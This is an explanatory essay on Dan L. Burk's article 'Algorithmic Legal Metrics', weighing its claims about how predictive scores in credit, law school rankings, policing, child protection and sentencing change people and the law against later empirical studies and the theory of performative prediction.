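# Dan L. Burk's "Algorithmic Legal Metrics": how scoring people changes them and the law

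## What the article argues and what it argues against

*Algorithmic Legal Metrics* (2021) is a law review article by Dan L. Burk, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine. It is about using predictive scores to decide legal questions about a person, such as whether a defendant gets bail, whether a social worker visits a family, or how much care a driver owes to strangers. A legal metric is a number that someone computes about a person and then uses to decide that person's rights, duties or treatment. According to Burk, earlier critics mostly worried that such numbers were wrong, biased or secret. He thinks they do damage even when they are accurate and open to inspection, because people and institutions change once someone starts scoring them, and because a score soon becomes a judgment of character.

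Two developments prompted the article. Public agencies were already using predictions to identify families at risk of child abuse, inform bail and parole decisions, station police officers, allocate public assistance and screen immigrants. Some legal scholars wanted to go much further. They proposed what they call personalized law, which would use data about individuals to set different legal rules for each person. For instance, courts now judge negligence by how a hypothetical reasonably prudent person would have behaved, but Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat suggested in 2016 that a court could compute a separate standard of care for each defendant.

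The inheritance version shows what these scholars hoped to gain. When someone dies without a will, the law divides the estate by a general formula. In *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (2014), Porat and Strahilevitz pointed to research on the wills people write. In that research, 55% of married fathers left everything to their spouse, compared with 34% of married mothers. Widows received about 80% of their husbands' estates, while widowers received about 40% of their wives'. A wife has some reason for caution, since a widower is more likely than a widow to remarry and spend the money on a second family. So the law might start with different defaults for men and women. In the more ambitious version, a court would study the dead person's consumer behavior, find people with similar habits and traits who did leave wills (Porat and Strahilevitz call them "guinea pigs"),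 and divide the estate the way they divided theirs.

More property would then go where its owner wanted, and fewer people would need to pay for a will. Better fit is the main attraction of personalized law. Its advocates also expected fewer human errors. Burk quotes Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, who wrote in 2016 that the biases and inconsistencies of individual judgments "can largely be washed away using advanced data analytics".

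Burk says these proposals show a "breathtaking degree of naiveté" about how classification works. He treats them as one body of work, though people can opt out of some and not others. Anyone who dislikes a predicted will can write a real one, but nobody can opt out of a duty of care. Even the freedom to replace a predicted will is limited in practice. Porat and Strahilevitz themselves observe that people are unusually likely to leave inheritance defaults in place, because they avoid thinking about their own deaths.

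### Three questions about algorithms and governance

Burk borrows a scheme from Lucas Introna of Lancaster University Management School to explain what earlier writers missed. Some writers study governance by algorithms, asking whether automated systems administer the law efficiently, justly and democratically. Others study governance of algorithms, meaning how to keep the systems accurate, unbiased and within the law. Burk is interested in governmentality, the French philosopher Michel Foucault's term for power that works by shaping how people govern themselves. A standard illustration is the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching and so behave as if one always is. Burk applies this idea to algorithms by asking how they change people and institutions.

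Introna (2016), in *Algorithms, Governance, and Governmentality*, examines a more ordinary case, Turnitin, a program that about 3,500 universities and colleges were then using to detect plagiarism. It looks for strings of characters in a student's essay that match texts in its database, and reports the matching share as a percentage. It therefore misses students who rewrite copied passages skillfully and catches weaker writers, often those working in a second language. Students worried about their percentages on internet forums, and for $7.95 a paper they could run an essay through a checking service before handing it in. Introna concludes that students come to think of good writing as writing in which the software finds no match. His evidence makes this mechanism easy to believe but is thin for so general a claim. It consists of some forum posts, a customer's testimonial and an analysis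 of how the matching works, with no comparison of how students wrote before and after Turnitin.

Burk takes up governmentality because legal scholars had almost entirely ignored it and because he thinks it comes before the other questions. To check whether an algorithm complies with our rules, we have to assume that the rules stay the same while we check, and he suspects that they don't. He had raised a similar suspicion in his 2019 essay "Algorithmic Fair Use", about programmers building a legal standard into software. His example was fair use, the flexible exception in American copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying, and he argued that whatever the software allowed would gradually become the standard. *Algorithmic Legal Metrics* concerns the inverse case, in which lawmakers build the output of software into a legal standard.

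### How a person's records become a score

Burk disputes the assumption, held by many people who trust predictive scores, that enough data will simply reveal the facts. He responds by describing what happens to the data.

The data start as records that different bodies kept for different purposes, such as court dockets, insurance files, purchases, location traces and search queries. To combine them, engineers convert everything to a common format, which turns differences of kind into differences of amount. They delete whatever they consider superfluous, including punctuation and certain words in a text file. They link records across sources and impose one set of categories on all of them, which may override the original record-keepers' categories. The system splits the files into pieces, spreads the work over many processors and searches for patterns. Its designers assume that some mathematical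 function connects the inputs to the outcome of interest, so the software tests candidate functions and keeps those that fit best. The system then assigns each new person to a category, on the assumption that people with similar records will behave alike in future.

The system ultimately scores a data double, a profile it has assembled from a person's records to stand in for the person. In the inheritance proposal, the data double would be a dead man's consumer history, and the court would in effect be asking what people who shopped like him had wanted. This is why Burk says that personalized law would really be "radically depersonalized law".

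People make choices throughout this process, including which records to use, which details to ignore, which categories to impose and what outcome to predict. The software finds far more correlations than anyone could use, so engineers have to choose the best or most interesting ones. They also decide how closely the model should follow its data, since a model that follows it too closely picks up coincidences and one that follows it too loosely misses real patterns. Burk reverses these two errors, but his point that the decision requires judgment is still correct. He concludes that people construct scores rather than find them, and that no score can be neutral.

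Burk is right that turning data into scores involves choices that carry values. An engineer cannot learn from any amount of data what "careless" ought to mean. But some of the steps he cites give his argument little support. Splitting files across processors, for example, is a computing convenience, and engineers try to do it without changing the result. More importantly, a constructed number can still be informative. A weather forecast depends on choices about stations and models, but anyone can check it against the actual weather. Burk also claims at one point that a data double is neither accurate nor inaccurate about the person behind it, which is hard to reconcile with his later concession that profiles may be accurate.

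The rules and judges that a score would replace are selective too. A uniform rule discards more about a person than a score does; a court applying the usual inheritance formula looks at little beyond which relatives survived. Burk himself describes machine learning as an extension of human judgment, with the same messy selectivity. If that's so, his argument against neutrality applies equally to the score and the judge. The argument is worth making because it undermines the idea that scores have special authority, but to show that a score is worse than a judge, Burk needs to look at what scores do to people.

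### What scoring does

Burk draws on sociology for this. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines commensuration as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric. It turns different qualities into amounts on one scale. A course grade, for example, combines an essay, an exam and a term of class discussion into a single number. Someone who sees only the number can't tell a silent student with a brilliant essay from a talkative one with an average essay. Burk is interested in how this affects people's attention, since they look at what the number includes and forget the rest.

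Reactivity, which Burk mostly calls "reflexivity", is the tendency of people and institutions to change because someone is measuring them. The students who ran their essays through a checker before submitting them were reacting in this sense. Sometimes the reaction confirms the measurement, which makes the score self-fulfilling. For example, a low credit score brings a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

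Performativity is a broader idea, the power of a model or measure to make the world more like its own description. Burk takes it from sociologists who study markets. He cites findings that people who study economics as undergraduates become more selfish, and so more like the people in the textbook. Sociologists distinguish degrees of the effect. In generic performativity, people outside the economics profession merely adopt its ideas. In effective performativity, using a model changes how a market operates. In Barnesian performativity, the strongest form, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using the model makes its predictions come true. Burk says economic models have such power "in at least some cases, and possibly with some frequency", but he writes without this caution that algorithms create their own social facts. Many algorithms may do so, but his evidence about economic models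 doesn't show it.

### The argument in steps

Burk's argument can be summarized as a short chain of claims. He has evidence for some of them, and others are forecasts.

1. Whoever builds a score chooses what to keep, what to discard and what to predict, so no score is neutral. Burk documents this from published accounts of how the systems work.
2. Once a score exists, people attend to what it includes and neglect what it leaves out. He documents this too, with sociologists' studies of credit scoring and law school rankings.
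3. People and institutions react to their scores, and decisions that rely on a score can help make it come true. He has published work to cite for rankings, lending and policing. For child protection he is predicting.
4. Correcting the data does not stop any of this, and disclosing the method may make it worse, since it gives people a target to chase. This is largely inference, with credit scores and fitness trackers as the examples.
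5. People come to read the number as a verdict on character. The student with the highest mark is soon first in the class and then simply "the smartest". Burk draws on the sociologist Marion Fourcade for the mechanism, and he can point to people who consult credit scores when hiring or dating. That the same will happen to legal metrics is a prediction.
6. A finding of liability already carries blame, so the moral verdict in the score will seep into the verdict of the court. There it will also sharpen an old conflict in liberal societies between treating everyone alike and respecting each person as an individual. All of this is prediction, since the negligence score, his main example, was only a proposal.
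7. Lawmakers should therefore keep such scores out of the decisions where they do the most harm.

Burk bases his conclusions about law mostly on evidence from lending and higher education, and he gives three reasons for thinking that the effects will carry over. First, personalized law would borrow its techniques from personalized marketing. Second, after decades of economic analysis of law, American lawyers already tend to think of legal problems as market problems. Third, economists and the builders of predictive systems both assume that people already have stable preferences that can be detected, so their ways of thinking reinforce each other.

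These reasons make the carry-over plausible, but Burk often writes "inevitably" where they support something closer to "quite possibly". Courts have procedures that lenders lack. A defendant can argue back, a judge has to give reasons, and a higher court can reverse the decision. Burk replies that due process and disclosure remedy inaccurate scores but do nothing about the effects of accurate ones. That seems too quick, because a judge who has heard the defendant may give even an accurate score very little weight. Whether judges do so is an empirical question that the sociology of credit scoring can't answer.

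### What Burk would restrict

Burk concludes that legal metrics should be restricted selectively rather than banned. He expects tight budgets to push legal institutions toward scoring people, whatever scholars say, and he compares the metrics to toxic substances that may be useful, even curative, in limited doses. His short conference paper of the same title (Burk, 2020) had made a similar proposal, to identify the worst-affected areas and curtail or exclude automated decisions there.

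Two examples show roughly where Burk would draw the line. A city may use a predictive algorithm to anticipate traffic jams and place stop lights, but he regards using one to anticipate crime and place police officers as very different. Similarly, a hospital may use one to choose the most effective treatment, but he objects to treating that as equivalent to a court using one to decide who is liable when the treatment fails.

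Reactivity alone can't separate these cases, since drivers also change their routes when a city puts up new lights, and nobody minds much. The difference seems to lie in the later steps of the chain, because police officers and courts pass judgment on what somebody did and a stop light doesn't. So one might ask of any proposed score whether the decision it feeds carries blame. Burk never states such a test or lists decisions to protect, but he offers his account as a way to begin identifying them. Cases in between are harder to settle. A score that qualifies a family for public assistance may bring help the family badly needs, but Burk notes that other people may take it as a badge of failure. The examples of the stop light and the liability trial give a legislator little help in deciding what to do with such a score.

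## Credit scores and law school rankings

Most of Burk's evidence that scores change people comes from two American measures, the consumer credit score and the yearly law school ranking in *U.S. News & World Report*. Neither is a legal metric, and neither depends on machine learning.

### What a credit score counts

The best-known credit score is FICO, which the Fair Isaac Corporation computes from borrowing records such as mortgage payments, credit inquiries, unused credit lines and the length of a person's credit history. Someone who has paid rent on time for ten years but never borrowed has almost no such records. Burk argues that this leaves poorer people, including many members of racial minorities, invisible or misrepresented in a system that was partly meant to reduce bias in lending.

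The records also omit the reasons behind their entries. A late payment counts much the same whether the borrower was careless with money, lost a job, fell ill or never received the bill. The borrower can try to persuade the lender not to report it, but can add very little context once it is reported.

People then manage their credit to raise their scores, in ways that do not make them safer borrowers. Advisers tell consumers to keep old accounts they no longer use, because a long credit history helps. They also advise against closing any account, since that would reduce total available credit, even though each open account gives identity thieves another opportunity.

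The complaint about rent is now partly out of date. For decades Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from American lenders, accepted only Classic FICO scores. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), states on its page *Credit Scores*, updated in October 2026, that every approved lender may now use either Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0, which takes rent payments into account. The companies do not yet accept FICO 10T, a newer FICO model that also counts rent. Once (2026) reported in *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately* that lenders had used VantageScore for more than 9% of the mortgages the two companies securitized between May 1 and August 31, when only 50 lenders had access. An executive at one large lender estimated that a borrower who lands in a better price band under the new score might save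 a couple of thousand dollars on a $300,000 loan. That borrower's finances are the same under either score, which is good evidence for Burk's point that the choice of what to count has consequences.

Rent counts toward a credit score only if someone reports it, though, and in 2025 credit bureaus received rent records for just 13% of renters. In *Building Credit with Rent Data*, Toh (2026) estimated that with wider reporting, about 43% of American renters could see fairly large improvements in their scores, and another 17% could see modest improvements or declines. The second group includes 31% of renters who need credit and can't get it, compared with 9% of other renters. These estimates are rough because the survey had no credit files, so Toh inferred who had a thin file from people's guesses about their own scores.

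Much depends on whether landlords report only on-time payments or late ones too. If they report both, a tenant who withholds rent because the heating is broken may look the same as one who spent the money. Toh also notes that landlords like rent reporting because it motivates tenants to pay promptly. So the reform answers Burk's complaint about missing data, but it also lets credit scores influence another part of people's lives.

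### Law schools and their ranking

The *U.S. News* ranking combines reputation, bar passage, student quality and other measures into one weighted total. When Burk wrote, it did not measure the diversity of a school's students and faculty, student satisfaction or volunteer legal work. He drew mainly on the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who interviewed deans, other administrators, professors and prospective students for *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007).

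Their respondents described schools moving money toward whatever the formula counted. Merit scholarships went to applicants with high test scores. Career offices used time they might have spent advising students to pursue graduates for employment data. Some schools moved applicants with weaker scores into part-time programs, because the magazine then counted only full-time students' scores. Earlier rankings also influenced later ones, because the formula included a survey in which professors and lawyers rated schools across the country. They knew little about most of these schools, and an earlier ranking was an easy guide.

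Interviews can't show how much of this would have happened anyway, and deans have some reason to blame a magazine for unpopular decisions. But some of the behavior is hard to explain without the rankings. A school has little reason to move students with weak test scores into a part-time program unless only full-time students' scores are being counted.

In November 2022 Yale's law school, then ranked first, announced that it would stop giving data to *U.S. News*. Harvard's did the same that day, and dozens of others followed. Yale complained, among other things, that the formula penalized schools for funding their graduates' public-interest fellowships. *U.S. News* kept ranking the schools using public data, but it changed the formula. In the 2023 edition, it cut the weight of reputation surveys from 40% to 25% and of admission test scores from about 11% to 5%, and it dropped spending per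 student. It raised the weight of employment ten months after graduation to a third of the total and gave full credit for fellowships that schools funded themselves.

Burk mostly describes how measures influence the people they measure. Law schools also changed the formula used to rank them, but it took some of the richest schools in the country to do it, and a borrower with one late bill has no such leverage. The new formula still gives schools a target. But a school that works harder to find its graduates jobs is doing something its students want, so whether reactivity does harm depends a good deal on what the measure rewards.

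### When a prediction makes itself true

A hypothetical example shows how a credit score can be self-fulfilling. Suppose two borrowers, Ana and Beth, are identical in everything that affects repayment. Either would default 8% of the time on ordinary terms and 14% on harsh terms, because higher payments are harder to keep up. Their bank imposes harsh terms on anyone with a predicted risk of 11% or more. Its model predicts 8% for Ana and 14% for Beth, perhaps because Beth's records are thinner, so Ana gets ordinary terms and Beth gets harsh ones. About 80 of every thousand borrowers like Ana then default, compared with about 140 of every thousand like Beth, so both predictions come true.

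An auditor who compared the predictions with the outcomes would find nothing wrong, even though 60 of the defaults in Beth's group happened only because of the prediction. This example is the strongest support for Burk's claim that correcting a score for accuracy does not make it harmless.

The claim holds only if harsh terms push default past the bank's own cutoff. If they raised default only to 9%, the bank would find that its 14% prediction was too high, correct it to 9%, and offer Beth ordinary terms, which would end the loop.

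Computer scientists study such loops under the name "performative prediction". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey the field, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the process generating the data stays the same whatever model people use. In performative prediction, using a model θ produces its own distribution of data, D(θ). A model θ* is a stable point if it has the lowest error on the data that result from using it:

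θ* minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ*)) over all models θ.

A bank at a stable point can refit its model on new data and have no reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber.

For Ana and Beth, let R(p) be the default rate that follows a prediction p. R(p) is 8% when p is below 11%, and 14% otherwise. A prediction is stable when p = R(p), so 8% and 14% are both stable. A bank that starts by predicting 10% will observe 8% and settle there, while one that starts at 12% will settle at 14%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable point if changes in the model have a small enough effect on the data and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. The bank's cutoff violates the first condition, since moving a prediction from 10.9% to 11% raises the default rate by six percentage points.

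A stable model is not necessarily the best one. By the usual squared-error measure, the bank's average error in the example is about 0.07 if it predicts 8% for everyone and about 0.12 if it predicts 14%. The bank could keep predicting 14% indefinitely, because the data it collects while doing so would never show that 8% is better.

The most accurate rule for classifying people can have bad consequences. Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, models people who decide whether to behave well knowing how an algorithm will classify them from a noisy signal. In her numerical example, the best rule that rewards good signals leads 81% of people to behave well and classifies 78.7% correctly. A rule that rewards bad signals leads only 13% to behave well but classifies 80.1% correctly, because people are easier to classify when nearly all of them misbehave. Penn's result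 is theoretical, and no sensible lender would adopt the second rule on purpose.

### Do worse terms cause default?

It is hard to tell from a bank's own records whether real lending works like this. *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, a paper from November 2026, shows why with a simulated market in which higher interest rates drive away safer borrowers, who are more sensitive to cost. The remaining borrowers are riskier as a group, so the default rate rises with the interest rate even if no individual has become less likely to repay. Burk's argument requires the loan terms themselves to cause default, and he supports this by citing sociologists and legal scholars rather than experiments.

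Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman separated the two effects in *Observing Unobservables* (2009). A South African lender mailed 58,000 offers to former clients at randomly chosen interest rates, then surprised some of those who accepted with a lower rate, so people who had responded to the same offer ended up with different loans. Karlan and Zinman roughly estimated that 13% to 21% of default came from moral hazard, the effect of a loan's terms on how hard borrowers tried to repay. Some borrowers were also unexpectedly promised cheap future loans if they paid on time, so the estimate covers more than the effect of the interest rate.

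American mortgages provide a cleaner test of how payment size affects default. In *Payment Size, Negative Equity, and Mortgage Default* (2017), Andreas Fuster and Paul Willen studied adjustable-rate loans whose interest rates fell sharply for reasons unrelated to the individual borrowers. They estimated that halving the monthly payment cut the risk of delinquency by about 55%. This large effect came from a much bigger change in payments than a slightly worse credit score would usually cause.

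A bad credit record can affect a borrower beyond the terms of any one loan. Mark Garmaise and Gabriel Natividad found in *Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints* (2017) that Peruvians whose credit ratings fell by chance, because of currency movements, borrowed less for three years. These borrowers responded by paying down their most troubled loans, the opposite of what we would expect if low scores were self-fulfilling.

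Burk is right that worse loan terms can cause default. It is much less clear that the effect is usually large enough to make a credit score self-fulfilling, and the general claim that "credit scores do not merely predict default, but actually facilitate default" is too sweeping.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests a partial remedy: predicting default separately for each interest rate. Beth's file would then show 8% on ordinary terms and 14% on harsh ones, the same as Ana's, and the bank would have no reason to treat them differently. To learn those numbers, the bank would need evidence about how similar people fare on different terms. Burk doesn't consider this remedy, which repairs a fault that an ordinary accuracy check misses. Customers may also change their payment patterns to suit the model, a problem the survey regards as harder to fix.

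### Predictions that undo themselves

Burk's three grades of performativity fit lending fairly well. Consumers who start thinking about their finances in the scorer's terms show generic performativity. Banks' use of scores to set prices is effective performativity because it changes how the market operates. Beth's default is Barnesian performativity because using the model made its prediction true.

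Burk takes these grades from *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, but leaves out a fourth, counterperformativity, in which using a model makes the world less like the model. MacKenzie's example is portfolio insurance, a strategy based on option theory in which investors sold shares as prices fell. The theory assumed that prices would move smoothly and that sudden falls were practically impossible. In the crash of October 1987, sales by investors following the strategy may have helped cause such falls.

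The same could happen in lending. In a variant of the invented example, the bank responds to a high predicted risk by reducing the borrower's payments. Borrowers default 14% of the time without this help and 8% with it. If the bank predicts 14%, it helps and 8% default, but if it predicts 8%, it doesn't help and 14% default. No prediction comes true, so there is no stable point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the everyday example of an app that reports a clear road, which drivers then fill.

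The same score can therefore be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, depending on what people do with it. This is another reason to doubt Burk's unqualified claim about algorithms and social facts. Even credit scores may become less informative through use. If people keep idle accounts open to raise their scores, an old account is weaker evidence of how its owner handles money.

### Disclosure and self-improvement

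In *The Scored Society* (2014), Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale argued that people should be able to inspect and challenge the scores that affect them. A borrower can't correct an error she can't see, and outsiders will struggle to find discrimination in a secret formula. Opponents' main objection to disclosure is that people who know what a formula counts will game it. Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg replied that changing a score is often difficult even for someone who knows what goes into it.

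Burk doubts that disclosure would reveal much. Companies have valuable trade secrets to protect, and most judges and legislators couldn't read the code anyway. With machine learning, even experts may be unable to explain why a system arrived at a particular rule. His more original objection is that successful disclosure can lead people to manage themselves for the scorer's benefit. Both sides of the gaming dispute ask whether people will make the score less accurate, and Burk thinks they overlook scorers who want people to respond.

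Burk's example is the credit industry, which first opposed disclosure, arguing that consumers would manipulate their scores, and later accepted some disclosure so that consumers could raise them. These positions rest on different ideas of what a score measures. A borrower who learns the formula and gains 40 points has made her score less accurate if creditworthiness is a fixed trait, but has made progress if it is a trait she can improve. In the second case, publishing the formula helps others do the same.

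Burk suspects that the industry changed its position to find more customers for loans and to sell people their own scores. That is plausible, but even if he is right, a borrower who gets a cheaper mortgage also benefits. His better point is that wealthier people can take more advantage of disclosure, because they have more opportunities to do what the formula rewards.

Burk is less convincing when he treats all such self-management alike. Keeping an unused credit card open does little except improve the record, while paying a bill on time also avoids a late fee. Experiments suggest that disclosure encourages both kinds of behavior. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021), Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman report an experiment with more than 400,000 American student-loan borrowers. Those who received messages inviting them to view their scores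 made fewer late payments, and their scores rose slightly. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsung Knight report something closer to gaming. They paid people in Kenya according to how an algorithm classified their smartphone use. When the researchers disclosed the rules, participants changed how they used their phones to earn more. Rules designed to anticipate such changes worked better than standard ones, so a scorer may be able to disclose a formula without making it useless.

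European law has since moved toward disclosure. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if a lender relies heavily on it. The legal restrictions on such decisions then apply to the agency, even if the lender makes the final choice. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had produced the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the customer's right to an explanation.

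The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. This avoids Burk's worry about incomprehensible code, but it also gives her the kind of target he warns about. Still, withholding the explanation seems unlikely to leave her freer, since a customer who learns that an unpaid bill made the difference can pay it or show that it was never hers.

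## Scores used by police, courts and child protection agencies

Burk could cite published work on predictive policing, but he was only predicting that scores would make parents more dangerous to their children and change how courts reason. Researchers have since published trials from two child protection agencies and interviews with judges who had a risk tool available, which provide evidence on some of these predictions.

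### Patrols and crime records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where more will occur, and commanders send patrols there. Officers then record crimes they would otherwise have missed, and these records are used in the next forecast.

Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of crime, but police have so far recorded 70 crimes in one and 30 in the other. If commanders divide patrols in that proportion, and officers find crimes equally often wherever they go, the next 100 records will also split 70 to 30. The new data will seem to confirm that the first neighborhood has more crime. Ensign and Friedler (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that this feedback can keep sending police back to the same neighborhoods whatever the true crime rates. Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback but don't remove it.

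Ensign and Friedler also found a fix, which is to discard a larger share of the new records from heavily patrolled places before updating the forecast. In the example, the software would keep 30% of the new records from the first neighborhood and 70% from the second, leaving 21 from each. The forecast could then reflect that the two places have equal crime.

Simulations based on real cities suggest that the loop's effects vary. The AI Incident Database describes how Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed drug-crime records from Oakland, California, into the algorithm of PredPol, a commercial program. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighborhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. In most of the Baltimore simulations in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026),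 Black neighborhoods received more police, but this varied with the type of crime and the algorithm. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than the older practice of patrolling fixed hotspots, but in most scenarios it amplified bias faster, so a short test could make it look better than it is.

The main field evidence comes from three Los Angeles police divisions, where Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) compared the forecasting method behind PredPol with the judgment of crime analysts in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. Each day, one of the two methods was chosen at random to select the patrol areas, which were twenty 150-by-150-meter squares per shift. They estimated that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols guided by analysts had no significant effect.

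Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, then compared arrests on the algorithm's days with arrests on the analysts' days. The racial and ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly. Total arrests in each division fell or stayed the same on the algorithm's days. Officers made more arrests inside the algorithm's squares than inside the analysts', but this difference disappeared or reversed after adjusting for the higher crime in the algorithm's squares.

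Two of these three authors helped found PredPol, but the study's design is a bigger limitation than this conflict of interest. Like the algorithm, the analysts worked from past crime records, so both methods may have shared the same bias. The methods also took turns in the same divisions, so any distortion that built up in the records would have affected both. The algorithm forecast burglaries and car thefts, which victims usually report, so the feedback loop would have been weaker than with drug crime. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* is good evidence that the algorithm did no worse than the analysts over a limited period, but only weak evidence about the feedback loop.

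In a later essay mostly about patents and copyright, *Racial Bias in Algorithmic IP*, Burk (2022) suggests a second loop, in which a forecast can change the neighborhood itself. In this account, property values fall, insurers charge more, and residents who can afford to leave move out, while poorer residents remain, policed by officers who expect trouble. The forecast would then raise actual crime as well as recorded crime. Burk cites research for the recording loop but none for this one. Forecasts may also have the opposite effect. If the Los Angeles patrols did prevent crime, the forecasts became partly wrong because police acted on them.

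### Families reported for abuse or neglect

American child protection agencies receive about four million calls a year, and workers often have only minutes to decide which families to investigate. Some agencies now give workers a score that estimates the risk to each child. Burk worries that being inspected and judged would make parents stressed and irritable, and so more likely to get angry or make mistakes with their children.

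Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomized trial with 4,681 cases in Colorado. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to go through new reports. In cases chosen at random, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the agency was to remove the child from home within two years. The score was computed from child protection records the workers could already see. They were free to ignore it, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

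Hospitalizations for injuries fell by 6 percentage points, or 29%, among children whose teams could see the score. The teams investigated no more families than before, but they chose different ones. They investigated children at greater risk of harm even when the score did not flag them. Notes from the meetings suggest that this was because the family's history was already summarized, so workers paid more attention to the new allegation and to which adult had custody.

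This trial tested how caseworkers use a score. It could not test how scoring affects parents, because only the screening teams had the score, and families the agency decided not to investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them. The results count somewhat against Burk's fear, because if investigations usually made homes more dangerous, directing them to the children most at risk should have increased injuries. This evidence is indirect, though, since the trial randomized who could see a score, not who was investigated.

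*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a second trial, which covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score increased services and foster-care placements for the children with the highest predicted risk, and it reduced later reports of maltreatment. There was no evidence that it widened racial disparities. The drop in reports is encouraging, but some of it may have occurred because children in foster care were no longer in the homes that people had been reporting.

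The increase in placements matters because some scores predict placement. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that the first version of its score predicted both new reports and removal from home. Later versions predict only removal, because people may report a family again for reasons other than serious abuse. But the agency itself removes children. If a high score makes officials more willing to remove a child, and the score's makers then count the removal as a correct prediction, the score is self-fulfilling even if the parents never react. This loop seems more likely than the one Burk describes. An agency can look for it by checking scores against outcomes it doesn't control, as Grimon and Mills did with hospital records.

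### Judges who ignored the tool

Burk claims that legal metrics "inevitably alter or entirely displace" the standards they are meant to quantify, but Pennsylvania's experience casts doubt on "inevitably". In 2020 the state introduced a tool that estimates a convicted person's risk of reconviction, to help judges find candidates for alternative sentences. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 23 people about the tool, including 15 criminal court judges. Only two of the judges regularly consulted it, and neither could remember a case where it had changed what they did. Others called it "useless" or "a non-thing". One judge didn't believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervisor during the interview to check.

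The judges who agreed to talk probably knew more about risk tools than most, which makes their indifference more striking. The state sentencing commission also found no effect in its own figures. But the judges never saw a score, which weakens this as a test of Burk's claim. The commission had removed the score from the form after years of public criticism. The tool still adds up points for factors such as age and prior convictions, but for people at low or high risk it shows only the words "Additional Information", a suggestion that the judge order a background report. Many judges had no interest in changing when they ordered these reports, and some in the largest counties found them unhelpful.

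Where judges see risk assessments, they seem to use them selectively. Pruss cites research from Kentucky, where judges overrode recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, so a bail reform increased racial disparities. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. They also departed from the tool in favor of young people, whose sentences it would otherwise have lengthened. The law sometimes requires judges to keep their own standards. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case that Burk cites, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a recidivism score but not to let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

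A score can still have a large effect when officials want what it offers. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, note that New Jersey's pretrial detention fell by 67% after the state adopted risk assessments in 2017. They also warn that other reforms often happen at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute such changes to the score. They also describe employment caseworkers who largely ignored recommendations about which program would suit each jobseeker. They conclude that an agency should evaluate a score like any other policy change, by its effects on decisions and on people's lives. Burk would agree that accuracy is the wrong test, but the effects of scores vary much more than he allows.

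### Can reformers correct the bias?

To remedy biased scores, some reformers would let people inspect and correct their records, and others would clean the data before training a model. The law professor Anupam Chander argued in "The Racist Algorithm?" (2017) that the source of a disparity matters less than fixing it. He proposed "algorithmic affirmative action", in which designers would look for discriminatory results and adjust the system until it stopped producing them.

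Burk replies that a system which predicts social behavior from past behavior must carry forward whatever bias shaped the past. In *Racial Bias in Algorithmic IP* he separates technical bias, which makes a system inaccurate, from social bias, which can persist even in a system that works perfectly. Some facial recognition systems fail on darker skin because their makers trained them mostly on white faces. More varied photographs can reduce that technical bias, but the question of whether anyone should be identifying people by their faces would remain.

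Burk's main example is the use of zip codes to predict which prisoners will reoffend. Because American housing is segregated by race and income, a zip code is often a close substitute for race. Burk says the correlation between zip code and crime is accurate, and that this accuracy should trouble us. He thinks we should ask why a person's zip code predicts arrest so well, and why we tolerate that.

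Burk raises a good question, but his example is less clear-cut than he suggests. He moves from predicting arrests to predicting "criminal behavior", and these differ wherever police watch some neighborhoods more closely than others. A model that predicts arrests accurately can therefore be wrong about crime, which is a technical fault by his own definition. Pennsylvania's commission switched its tool from predicting rearrest to predicting reconviction partly for this reason. The correction to patrol predictions is another counterexample, because it adjusts for where officers were sent without requiring unbiased historical data. Burk's argument is stronger when the outcome itself is a judgment. His longest example is patent law, where data about past patents cannot show what the law ought to count as a "non-obvious" invention.

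He also doubts that human oversight helps, because the people checking the algorithm are the same people whose decisions biased its data. But Grimon and Mills found that when workers had the score, they no longer investigated low-risk Black children at unusually high rates. They also estimate that the algorithm alone would have subjected Hispanic and low-income children to disproportionate investigation, and that the workers prevented this. Combining the two could help even if both were biased, as long as they made different mistakes.

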